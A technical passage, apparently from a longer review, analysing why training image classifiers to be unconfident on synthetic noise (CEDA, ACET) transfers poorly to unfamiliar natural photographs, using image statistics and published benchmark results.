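With ten classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the leading class's score falls to 0.01 when the confidence on a noise image falls to 0.11. When all classes have equal probability, the derivative is zero for every class. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives by each weight's effect on the scores, so at that point the noise image stops changing the weights, whatever cue the network used to recognise it.

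CEDA's penalty behaves differently near the end, because its push on the highest class score grows as confidence falls, reaching 0.9 at the even split. But as soon as that score falls, another class has the highest score and the penalty pushes that one down instead. When each of the ten classes has the highest score equally often, the pushes average to zero, so again no change to the weights would consistently reduce the loss.

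Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, describe the same problem in a classifier whose only task is to separate images from noise. It can reach very high accuracy without learning anything meaningful about images, and from then on its weights practically stop changing. A CEDA network keeps learning from its labelled photographs, but it learns how the ten known classes differ from each other, such as cats from dogs, and nothing pushes it to learn how they differ from everything else. This would also explain the failure that Hendrycks and colleagues reported with noisy outliers.

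### Classifying data against a uniform reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) offer an older and more optimistic theory of training against artificial samples. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* defines an anomaly as a point where $h(x)$, the density of the data relative to a chosen reference distribution such as the uniform one, is low. The task is to find the normal region, where $h(x)$ exceeds a level $\rho$, from samples.

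They turn the task into a classification problem with two labels. Data points get one label, artificial points from the reference get the other, and the two groups have total weights $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ and $1-s$. The probability that a point at $x$ belongs to the data is then

$$P(\text{data}\,|\,x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

This exceeds one half exactly where $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$, so a classifier that makes as few errors as possible recovers the normal region. When the labels are certain, CEDA's ideal output has the same boundary, with $h = p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ and $\lambda$ in place of $\rho$. The ideal output has full confidence where the relative density $h$ exceeds $\lambda$ and splits probability evenly among the classes elsewhere.

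Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin, approaches the smallest possible error as the samples grow without limit. In tests on two artificial problems in ten dimensions, with 1,000 data points and 2,000 reference points, their method was mostly second only to methods that assume Gaussian data, and these data were nearly Gaussian. On 12 measurements of a computer's network traffic, it did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians and clearly better than two other methods.

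In ten dimensions, a box half as wide as the space in each direction takes up 1/1,024 of the volume, so about two of the 2,000 reference points would fall inside. From those points, the classifier can learn that part of the box contains no data. In 3,072 dimensions, the expected number of points in such a box is practically zero for any sample a computer could produce, and the theorem does not specify how many samples are enough.

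*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), by Rhodes and colleagues, gives a rough figure for the limit. It measures the gap between two distributions by their KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over samples from the first one. Estimating the ratio with a classifier typically worked for gaps up to about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Estimates for larger gaps were often badly wrong, and in a one-dimensional test, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. The gap between the half-width box and uniform noise is 6.9 nats in ten dimensions, passes 20 nats at 29 dimensions and reaches about 2,130 nats at the size of a CIFAR image.

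*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives a one-dimensional example of the problem. Two bell curves of standard deviation 1 are centred on $m$ and $-m$. Their true density ratio is $e^{2mx}$, so the ideal classifier has a slope of $2m$. If $m$ is 5, a few thousand samples from each curve will almost certainly leave a gap around zero. Any threshold in the gap separates the samples perfectly, so they do not determine where in the gap the boundary belongs. With such a threshold, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the fitted slope grows without bound instead of settling at 10.

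Rhodes and colleagues tried to close the gap with a chain of intermediate distributions that blend image and noise, so that every classifier has a hard enough task. Yadin and colleagues report that this method captured the distribution of MNIST digits but failed on CIFAR-10. Generative models, which estimate the density of the data without a reference sample, can also fail on unfamiliar photos. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one trained on CIFAR-10 gave photos of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

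Steinwart and colleagues also warn that, in any number of dimensions, a detector can come close to the best possible result against its reference distribution and still perform poorly on the anomalies its user cares about, because that distribution is part of the definition of an anomaly.

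## Why is noise so easy to tell from real images?

A noise image stops changing the network's weights once the network can distinguish it from real images, which takes very little information. For uniform noise, the average difference between neighbouring pixels is enough on its own.

### One number for uniform noise

Let $X$ and $Y$ be neighbouring values in the same colour channel. In uniform noise they are independent, and their absolute difference $t$ has the density $2(1-t)$, because small differences can arise in more ways than large ones. Its mean and variance are

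$$\int_0^1 2t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{1}{6}-\frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{18}$$

The standard deviation for one pair is therefore 0.236. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image split into 1,536 non-overlapping pairs, and averaging over them reduces the standard deviation to $0.236/\sqrt{1536}$, or 0.006. Almost every uniform noise image has an average neighbour difference between 0.315 and 0.351.

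Photographs usually lie far below 1/3. A photograph with some sky, some fur and a few outlines might have a value of 0.05 (an illustrative figure), which is 47 standard errors below 1/3. A much busier photograph, at 0.15, would still be 30 standard errors below. A classifier could put a threshold at 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent values is to fall far from its mean, a uniform noise image has less than a one in a billion chance of falling below this threshold, so most likely none of five million noise images would.

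Noise is easy to tell from a photograph because each pixel in a photograph can largely be predicted from its neighbours. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes an experiment by Kersten in which people guessed missing pixels in a picture with 16 grey levels. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that each pixel carried about 1.4 bits of information. In uniform noise with 16 levels, each pixel would carry the full 4 bits, and people would guess right one time in sixteen on average.

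Uniform noise images also all lie at nearly the same distance from a mid-grey image. The squared difference between one value and 0.5 has a mean of 1/12 and a variance of 1/180. Over 3,072 values, the squared distance averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 4. The squared distance between two noise images averages 512, with a standard deviation of about 11. Uniform noise can in principle produce any image, but nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell around mid-grey.

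Photographs vary much more in their squared distance from mid-grey. A foggy scene centred on mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a squared distance of 31, and an entirely black image has 768. Some photographs will by chance have a squared distance of about 256, as noise does, so this measure separates photographs from noise less reliably than the neighbour difference does.

### Permuted pixels

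A shuffled photograph has the same colours as the original, so a test based on the histogram can't tell them apart, but the neighbour test can. After the shuffle, two neighbours are two random pixels of the photograph, so the expected difference between them is the average difference over all pairs of pixels. If the values are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation $s$, this average is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. For $s = 0.25$ it is 0.28, compared with the 0.05 assumed before the shuffle.

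A fixed threshold would miss some shuffled images. A foggy photograph with a standard deviation of 0.04 has a neighbour difference of only about 0.045 after shuffling, less than many sharp photographs. Dividing by the contrast solves this. If $\rho$ is the correlation of neighbouring pixels,

$$\frac{\text{mean squared neighbour difference}}{\text{variance of the pixels}} = 2(1-\rho)$$

The ratio is close to 2 for a shuffled photograph, however foggy the original, and 0.1 for a photograph with a neighbour correlation of 0.95.

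### Smooth noise and the spectrum of photographs

Smooth noise can pass both versions of the test. After rescaling, its average neighbour difference is about 0.09 at a filter width of one pixel and 0.04 at 2.5 pixels, and it matches the illustrative photograph at roughly 1.8 pixels. Its neighbouring pixels are also highly correlated. To tell it from a photograph, one has to look at other regularities of photographs, which vision researchers have studied since the 1980s to learn what kind of input the eye and brain are adapted to.

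One of these regularities is the power spectrum. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, each a sine wave with its own direction, position, frequency $f$ (the number of stripes that fit across the image) and amplitude (the strength of the pattern). The power is the amplitude squared. In white noise, which includes uniform noise, all frequencies have the same power on average. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) analyzed six photographs of scenes in England and Greece, none with buildings or roads, and found that in all six the amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$ and the power as $1/f^2$. Field acknowledged that the sample was small and possibly biased, but the many later measurements that Simoncelli and Olshausen reviewed also found power falling with an exponent near 2.

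The rule means that each doubling of the frequency contributes equally to the contrast, because the number of patterns between $f$ and $2f$ grows as $f^2$, which cancels the fall in power. A photograph therefore has about as much contrast in its broad shapes as in its fine detail, and shrinking or enlarging it does not change the form of the spectrum. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, calls this scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of natural images. The invariance also gives some reason to expect the same rule in CIFAR images, which are shrunken photographs.

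For noise, the shares follow from the recipe. A Gaussian filter of width $\sigma$ multiplies the power at frequency $f$ by $e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2/32^2}$ in an image 32 pixels wide. The table gives the approximate share of the contrast energy (the summed power) in each band:

| Stripes across the image | Uniform noise or permuted pixels | Smooth noise, $\sigma = 1$ | Smooth noise, $\sigma = 2.5$ | Ideal $1/f^2$ photograph |
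|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1% | 11% | 51% | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | 5% | 33% | 46% | 25% |
| 4 to 8 | 19% | 47% | 3% | 25% |
| 8 to 16 | 75% | 9% | less than 0.001% | 25% |

Uniform noise has more fine detail than real images, and smooth noise has less. Blurring shifts the noise's energy from high frequencies towards low ones, but no single filter width spreads it evenly over the frequency bands.

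Individual photographs deviate from the rule. Field lists the night sky and a field of grass as exceptions, and the power falls more steeply in close-up photographs of faces than in landscapes. Out-of-focus photographs also lack fine detail. A classifier that used only the spectrum would therefore confuse some photographs with smooth noise, especially at a filter width of one pixel.

### Edges depend on aligned waves

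Noise would not look like a photograph even if its spectrum exactly matched that of natural scenes. Simoncelli and Olshausen show an image made from Gaussian noise with this spectrum, and it contains no edges or contours. They also show a photograph filtered so that all frequencies have equal power, and its lines, edges and contours remain visible.

The missing ingredient is the position of the waves, called their phase. A sharp edge between dark and bright is a sum such as

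$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

Every wave in this sum crosses zero on its way up at $x = 0$, and together they make a sudden jump. If each wave is instead shifted sideways by its own random distance, the amplitudes and the spectrum stay the same, but an irregular ripple replaces the jump. In photographs, waves of many frequencies line up at the edges of objects. In uniform noise their phases are random, and a Gaussian blur changes only their amplitudes, so smooth noise has random phases too. For the same reason, blurring a shuffled photograph cannot restore its edges.

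A filter that responds to stripes of one width and direction can measure the difference between noise and photographs. Its response is near zero over most of a photograph, because sky, walls and skin have little structure at that scale, but it is very large in a few places. A histogram of the responses therefore has a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a bell curve. In smooth noise, each response is a weighted sum of many independent values, so the histogram is close to a bell curve. A response beyond four standard deviations then occurs at about one in 16,000 positions, or once in fifteen images of 1,024 positions. If the responses to photographs follow a Laplace distribution, a simple model with long tails, each image would have three or four such responses on average.

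Strong filter responses also occur together in photographs. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe pairs of filters whose responses are uncorrelated, but when one response is strongly positive or negative, the other varies more widely. They attribute this at least partly to long contours. Photographs have busy and calm areas, while noise from one of these recipes is about equally busy everywhere.

### What an early layer can compute

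A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. The neighbour test needs two such filters per colour channel. One subtracts the right pixel $b$ from the left pixel $a$, the other subtracts $a$ from $b$, and the ReLU units after them set negative results to zero. The sum is the absolute difference:

$$\max(0,\,a-b) + \max(0,\,b-a) = |a-b|$$

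Six filters cover all three channels. Averaging their outputs over the image, as many classifiers already do before their final layer, gives the average neighbour difference. The first layer of an ordinary image network has room for dozens of filters, so these six use only a small part of it.

To tell smooth noise from real images, the network also needs a measure of very fine detail. One such measure is a filter that adds the pixels on one diagonal of a two-by-two block and subtracts those on the other. In an image with independent pixels, the root mean square response of this filter is 1.41 times the root mean square difference between neighbouring pixels. For smooth noise the ratio is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring pixels. This is 0.67 at a filter width of one pixel and 0.28 at 2.5 pixels. An image that followed the $1/f^2$ rule exactly would have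 a ratio of about 1.15. Real photographs scatter around that value and blurry ones fall well below it, so the separation is less extreme than the 47 standard errors for uniform noise.

A third filter can look for edges. A ReLU unit that computes $\max(0,\,a-b-0.5)$ outputs zero unless brightness drops by more than half the full range from one pixel to the next. That almost never happens in smooth noise, but it often does at the outlines of objects. A few local measurements like this distinguish most photographs from all the noise that CEDA uses, without requiring the network to represent object parts such as wheels or ears.

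### The shortcut

These tests allow a network to satisfy the noise penalty without becoming more cautious about photographs of unknown things. For uniform noise, the whole solution fits in one line. Take an ordinary classifier whose scores $f_k$ lie between −5 and 10 for all valid images. Let $r$ be the average neighbour difference of the image, let $g = \max(0,\, r - 0.25)$, and replace each score with

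$$s_k = \max(0,\; f_k + 5 - 300\,g)$$

For a photograph with $r$ below 0.25, $g$ is zero and every score rises by 5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change. For uniform noise, $g$ is about 0.083 and $300\,g$ is about 25, so every score falls to zero and every class gets the same probability. The noise penalty is then at its minimum, and the test accuracy on photographs is unchanged.

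For a photograph of a giraffe with a neighbour difference of 0.05, $g$ is again zero, so this classifier is exactly as confident as it was without any noise training. Nothing in the loss favours a more careful solution.

Training does not necessarily find such a solution just because it exists. The most direct evidence that it does is a remark by Hendrycks and colleagues that their classifier quickly memorised the pattern of noisy outliers and gained nothing from it. However, their outliers were photographs with noise added, not pure noise, and they report the outcome in a few sentences without figures. They also limit the claim to complex in-distribution data.

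Still, noise added to a photograph leaves a similar trace. Grain with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the neighbour difference in a flat patch of sky from nearly zero to 0.11. Noisy photographs are, if anything, harder to detect than pure noise, because they keep their objects, colours and main outlines. If a network quickly finds the statistical pattern in these images, it should find it at least as quickly in pure noise.

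Hendrycks and colleagues met a similar problem with text. Their detectors were weaker when they did not process the outlier sentences to resemble the training text more closely. They explain that the network may find "easy-to-learn cues" and meet the objective in an unintended way. In another experiment, giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and other images without plausible local statistics. The detectors' abilities to recognise noise and to recognise unfamiliar objects thus seem to be partly separate.

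Work on natural outliers points the same way. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors to accept one CIFAR-10 class and reject the other nine, using a single natural image as the only training outlier. They searched for the image that worked best on the test set, so the absolute results are optimistic. They then repeated the experiment after removing almost all fine detail from every image in training and testing, which left a block of only four by four frequencies per channel. The AUROC hardly changed:

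| Images in training and testing | Ordinary two-class classifier | One-class method |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.699 | 0.777 |
| Only the lowest frequencies kept | 0.685 | 0.775 |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 0.664 | 0.688 |

The one-class method trains the network to map accepted images close to a common centre. Both detectors could work without the frequencies in which uniform noise differs most from photographs, so a network that learns to measure fine grain has learned something barely needed to detect natural anomalies. In the last row, however, fine detail alone also provided useful information, particularly for the ordinary classifier.

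Hein and colleagues' results on altered noise fit the same explanation. For uniform noise, moving every value towards 0.5 by at most 0.3 lowers the average neighbour difference from 0.33 to 0.07, well within the range of photographs. Smooth noise needs the opposite change, and alterations of up to 0.3 are easily large enough to add fine detail and abrupt jumps. On the altered smooth noise, the networks trained with CEDA reached an MMC of 0.985 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.946 for SVHN, while the MNIST network stayed at 0.102. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because targeted alterations also fool networks that use no such shortcut.

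Training on noise could still affect confidence on photographs, even if the network learns this shortcut. A network that recognises smooth noise by its missing detail may also be less confident on an unknown photograph that lacks detail. The more closely unknown photographs resemble noise in the features the network uses, the more the low confidence would carry over to them.

### Why ordinary networks are confident on noise anyway

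Ordinary networks give noise high confidence, even though it is easy to recognise, because a network learns only what reduces the training loss. The missing boundaries around the classes, which Vasconcelos described, have the same explanation. In the construction above, the factor 300 sets how strongly roughness lowers the scores. If every photograph in the training set has a neighbour difference below 0.25, $g$ is always zero, so changing the 300 to 0 or −300 would not alter the loss. Backpropagation therefore computes a gradient of zero for this factor, and ordinary training has no way to find a useful value for it.

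An ordinary network contains filters that respond to abrupt changes, because they help to distinguish fur from metal. Noise activates these filters too, but their combined effect on the class scores is a by-product of learning to separate the known classes, so it may or may not help to separate noise from real images. On smooth noise, the AUROC of Hein and colleagues' ordinary networks was 0.998 for MNIST, 0.943 for SVHN, 0.827 for CIFAR-10 and 0.672 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network was closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect separation (1), although its first layer could have computed a nearly sufficient test.

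Generative models have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used low density as the sign of an anomaly. The model separated Gaussian noise from real images perfectly, but its AUROC for two-valued noise was 0.442, slightly worse than guessing. Additional training with natural outliers raised this only to 0.565.

Their classifiers learned the distinction far more easily. The table gives the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 classifier before and after ten epochs of additional training with natural images as outliers:

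| Test images | Ordinary classifier | After training with natural outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.799 | 0.998 |
| Blobs | 0.945 | 0.998 |

None of these outliers was synthetic noise. Training on them lowered the classifier's confidence on images unlike CIFAR-10, and on noise as well. Because of the shortcut, it is probably much harder to lower confidence on unfamiliar real images by training on noise.

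## Does low confidence on noise carry over to natural images of unknown things?

Low confidence on noise carries over to only some natural images. A CIFAR-10 classifier that also trains on smooth noise becomes much less confident about photographs of house numbers. Its confidence hardly changes on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like the training images but show different classes of objects. Most of the evidence comes from two conference papers, from 2019 and 2022, that both used small images.

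### Four classifiers with and without noise

Hein and colleagues trained two networks on each of four datasets, one normally and one with CEDA, for 100 epochs each. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and a ResNet, a deeper network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, for the other three. They didn't use the unknown test images in training, and they kept the same settings for every test set. Some earlier researchers working on detecting unknown images had tuned their settings separately for each test set, which makes results look better than they would be in use.

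The unknown images came from the other datasets in the group and from a few others: handwritten letters (EMNIST), small greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), classrooms from the LSUN collection, and ImageNet photographs without the classes that resemble CIFAR-10's. In the table, "excess removed" is the drop in MMC as a share of the largest possible drop, which would lower the MMC to 0.1 for ten classes or 0.01 for a hundred.

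| Trained on | Unknown images | MMC, ordinary | MMC, CEDA | Excess removed | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.492 | 0.105 | 99% | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.373 | 51% | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 5% | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 58% | 0.945 | 0.984 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 32% | 0.935 | 0.959 |
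| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 29% | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 0.725 | 0.574 | 24% | 0.939 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 68% | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.757 | 0.749 | 1% | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0% | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0% | 0.872 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 50% | 0.710 | 0.874 |
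| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 0.531 | 0.504 | 5% | 0.744 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 2% | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.592 | 0.581 | 2% | 0.690 | 0.678 |

The results differ most sharply between test sets for the CIFAR-10 network. Its MMC on smooth noise fell to 0.100, but this only shows that the training worked, since the test noise was made the same way as the training noise. The low confidence did carry over to house numbers. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network accepted 78% of the house numbers before CEDA and 15% after. CEDA brought no improvement on the other three sets.

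For the two CIFAR networks, the AUROC on photographs other than house numbers fell by 0.005 to 0.012 in five of six cases. Hein and colleagues report one value per network with no measure of spread, so changes this small could be chance, but a benefit large enough to matter in practice would have been visible.

The SVHN network improved on every set. With the threshold at 95%, the share of classroom images it accepted fell from 32% to 8%, and the share of CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 35% to 21%. The MNIST network lost nearly all its excess confidence on grey photographs, but this barely helped detection because the ordinary network already separated them from digits almost perfectly. It improved only slightly on letters, where better detection would have been useful.

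These results don't come from a general drop in confidence, because each CEDA network had nearly the same MMC on its own test images as its ordinary counterpart. The largest fall was 0.017, on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues comment that confidence is harder to reduce when the unknown images have a similar structure to the known ones.

### The same test with real outliers alongside

Hein and colleagues didn't compare noise with real images as training outliers, so their experiment can't show whether CIFAR-100 photographs are hard for noise training in particular or for any outlier training. Kristiadi and colleagues made that comparison. They mainly study Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, but they also trained ordinary networks with the outlier-exposure penalty. One version used smooth noise as outliers, and another used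 ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

For colour images they used WideResNet-16-4, a 16-layer ResNet with extra width. They trained it for 100 epochs, with 128 labelled images and 128 outliers in each step. They made their smooth noise only from permuted training images, whereas Hein and colleagues made half of theirs from uniform noise. The table gives FPR95 in percent. Judging by the paper's other scores, this is probably again the share of unknown images that the network accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

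| Trained on | Average over | Ordinary | Smooth noise | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | all test sets, as published | 22.4 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| SVHN | natural images only | 21.8 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | all test sets, as published | 52.4 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | natural images only | 47.9 | 39.9 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | all test sets, as published | 81.0 | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | natural images only | 75.9 | 75.7 | 68.2 |

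The published averages include each noise-trained network's score on the kind of noise it trained on. They make training on noise look almost as good as training on real outliers, particularly for CIFAR-100. Each average covers two sets of synthetic noise, one uniform and one smooth. The paper's detailed results for the noise-trained networks leave out the smooth noise, but the published averages can be reproduced only by including it with a value of about 0.

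The two noise sets account for 71% of the improvement for SVHN, 75% for CIFAR-10 and over 99% for CIFAR-100. On natural images alone, smooth noise improved the CIFAR-100 network by 0.2 percentage points, while real outliers improved it by nearly 8. For SVHN, real outliers almost eliminated the errors, while noise removed about a fifth of them.

The separate results for the CIFAR-10 network show where its remaining gain comes from:

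| Unknown images | Ordinary | Smooth noise | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 34.5 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Classrooms | 53.3 | 49.0 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, as colour images | 42.4 | 44.9 | 26.8 |

On house numbers, training with noise did slightly better than training with real photographs. The average for the other three sets is 52.3% for the ordinary network, 50.7% with noise and 37.5% with real photographs. Even the small gain on classrooms is uncertain. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who also tested on the LSUN classroom set, report that it has only 300 images. If Kristiadi and colleagues used the same 300, the gain of 4.3 points amounts to 13 photographs.

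Real outliers hardly helped in the CIFAR-100 row either, so that row is weaker evidence against noise than the results of Hein and colleagues suggest. In the opposite case, with a CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown images, both kinds of outlier made FPR95 slightly worse, raising it from 79.8% for the ordinary network to 80.5% with noise and 81.9% with real outliers. The two kinds differed more on the classroom images, where real outliers cut the CIFAR-10 network's errors by almost half and noise barely reduced them.

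Kristiadi and colleagues averaged their results over five prediction runs. An ordinary network produces the same output on every run, so the reported spread of zero doesn't show how much the results would change if the network were retrained. Their Bayesian networks give a rough idea of that variation. Eight variants of the CIFAR-10 network trained with smooth noise accepted between 6.6% and 26.0% of the house numbers, compared with 33.5% and 35.5% for the two Bayesian networks trained without it. On classrooms, the same variants ranged from 5.5 points better to 12.3 points worse. The gain on house numbers appears in two papers with different networks and penalties, but neither shows a dependable gain on photographs more like CIFAR-10.

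Noise worked best for networks trained on simple grey images. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the average FPR95 on natural and handwritten images was 77.0% with ordinary training, 40.1% with smooth noise and 24.2% with real outliers, so noise achieved about 70% of the reduction that real outliers did. For MNIST, the three figures were 15.5%, 11.3% and 8.1%.

### From smooth noise to uniform noise

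The detailed results of Kristiadi and colleagues also show whether low confidence carries over from one kind of noise to another. Their networks trained on smooth noise, and the test used uniform noise, which has neither the blur nor the colours of a training photograph. These are the FPR95 values in percent:

| Trained on | Ordinary | Smooth noise | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
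| Fashion-MNIST | 81.3 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.6 | 73.3 | 0.0 |

Training on smooth noise helped in every row, but the CIFAR-100 network still accepted almost three quarters of the uniform noise. The networks trained on real outliers rejected nearly all of it, although none had trained on noise.

Some Bayesian networks accepted more uniform noise after training on smooth noise. One group used variational Bayes, which learns a range for each last-layer weight during training. Its CIFAR-10 network accepted 13.8% of the uniform noise when trained without outliers. Of the four variants trained on smooth noise, one accepted 57.3% and the other three between 98% and 100%. Another group used the Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty of the weights after training. In that group, training on smooth noise reduced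 the share accepted from 92.8% to between 3.5% and 49.8%.

If a network learns to recognise smooth noise by its missing detail, that cue won't help it reject uniform noise, which has plenty of detail. The cue may even make the network more likely to treat uniform noise as a photograph. This would explain the failures, but not why other networks trained on the same noise did well. The networks probably learned different cues.

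Networks trained on real outliers also accept some inputs they should reject. After training with ImageNet photographs as outliers, the SVHN network still accepted 12.0% of the smooth noise, the CIFAR-10 network 14.2% and the CIFAR-100 network 65.2%. A user who expects blurred or blank-looking inputs, perhaps from a faulty camera, may therefore have reason to include smooth noise even when real outliers are available.

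### Noise optimised to raise confidence

CEDA's low confidence does not even extend to slightly altered noise. When Hein and colleagues optimised noise images in 200 small steps to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, its MMC returned to 0.985.

At every training step, their remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), alters each noise image in 40 steps to raise the network's confidence, then applies the penalty to train the network to be unsure of the result. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's MMC on optimised noise to 0.112, even though the test altered the noise for five times as many steps as training did.

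ACET's harder noise did not lower confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs. The MMC on them was 0.764 with ordinary training, 0.761 with CEDA and 0.764 with ACET. On classrooms, ACET gave 0.745, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.738. On house numbers, ACET lowered the MMC a little further, from 0.327 with CEDA to 0.263.

ACET helped the SVHN network much more. The network's MMC fell from 0.364 with CEDA to 0.148 with ACET on classrooms, and from 0.574 to 0.368 on ImageNet photographs. Harder noise thus strengthened the carry-over only where ordinary noise had already produced some.

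ACET also lowered confidence on test photographs altered to fool the network, from an MMC of 1.000 to 0.633 for CIFAR-10. But the AUROC for telling these from unaltered photographs was 0.512, barely better than guessing. ACET was also far from removing all overconfidence near the noise. When uniform noise was scaled up and projected back into the valid range, the ACET network for CIFAR-10 was overconfident on 3.4% of the images and the one for SVHN on 50.2%.

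### Do the unknown images share something simple with the noise?

A network may recognise noise by a simple measurement, such as the amount of fine detail. If so, it should also have low confidence on unknown images that fall on the noise side of that measurement, while its confidence on other unknown images should stay the same. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but it is an inference that neither paper tests.

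The MNIST results follow this pattern closely. Handwritten digits are thin white strokes on black, while smooth noise fills the picture with shades of grey. Greyscale photographs also fill the picture with shades of grey, and CEDA removed 99% of the excess confidence on them. It removed 51% on images of clothes, which cover a large part of the picture, and 5% on letters, which are thin strokes on black like the digits.

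For the CIFAR-10 network, the obvious measurement is fine detail, which smooth noise lacks. House-number photographs appear to lack it as well. The evidence comes from the PixelCNN++ model of Hendrycks and colleagues, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones and had learned to do so on CIFAR-10. The easier an image is to predict, the fewer bits the model needs to encode it. These are the chances that a random image from another collection needed more bits than a random CIFAR-10 photograph:

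| Collection | Chance of needing more bits |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.748 |
| LSUN | 0.764 |

Of these collections, only SVHN had images that were clearly easier to predict than CIFAR-10 photographs, and only on SVHN did noise training reliably help a CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-100 photographs were about as predictable as CIFAR-10 photographs, so predictability could hardly distinguish the two. This pattern suggests a link between predictability and the benefit of noise training, but low contrast also makes an image easier to predict, and smooth noise has its contrast stretched to the full range.

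The results for Fashion-MNIST are similar. Its pictures have flat black backgrounds and sharp outlines, which smooth noise lacks. In all three colour networks of Kristiadi and colleagues, noise training made detection of these pictures slightly worse, by 1.1 to 3.1 points.

Training on noise reduced the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 by 27.2 points on house numbers but only 4.3 on classrooms. Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain this gap. If house numbers were easier to reject after any outlier training because they have less to do with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles than other photographs do, real outliers should have produced a similar gap. Instead, they reduced FPR95 by 24.5 points on house numbers and 25.3 on classrooms.

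Other results fit less well. The SVHN network became less confident about CIFAR photographs, which probably have more fine detail than house numbers, so a lack of detail can't be what they share with smooth noise. Perhaps they share a variety of colour and brightness, since a house number often has just two main tones, while a classroom photograph and a smooth noise image both have many patches. But it is easy to find a suitable feature once the results are known, and an explanation that can use a different feature for each network is hard to refute. It is also hard to explain why training on noise lowered the Fashion-MNIST network's FPR95 on handwritten letters from 73.6% to 50.2%, since the letters have the same black background as the clothes.

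A direct test would be easy to run. If missing detail lowers the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, then gradually blurring CIFAR-100 photographs should lower it much faster after CEDA than after ordinary training, and adding fine grain to house numbers should restore it. A better test would be to measure fine detail in each unknown photograph and check whether, within a single dataset, confidence drops most on the smoothest photographs.

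Training on natural outliers can also fail to carry over to very different images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with natural images as outliers, which improved detection on most collections of unknown objects but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits are so unlike natural images. The paper concludes that the features separating known from unknown images differ from one collection to another. Training on noise has the same problem, though natural outliers seem to teach features that are useful for more of the photographs a classifier is likely to be given.

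### Why noisy photographs brought no gain

The gains on house numbers may be compatible with the failed attempt by Hendrycks and colleagues to use noisy images as outliers. Their outliers were training photographs with added Gaussian noise, so the obvious cue was extra grain. Clean photographs of unknown things don't have that grain, and house numbers are smoother still. If low confidence carries over only through shared features, such outliers should bring no gain.

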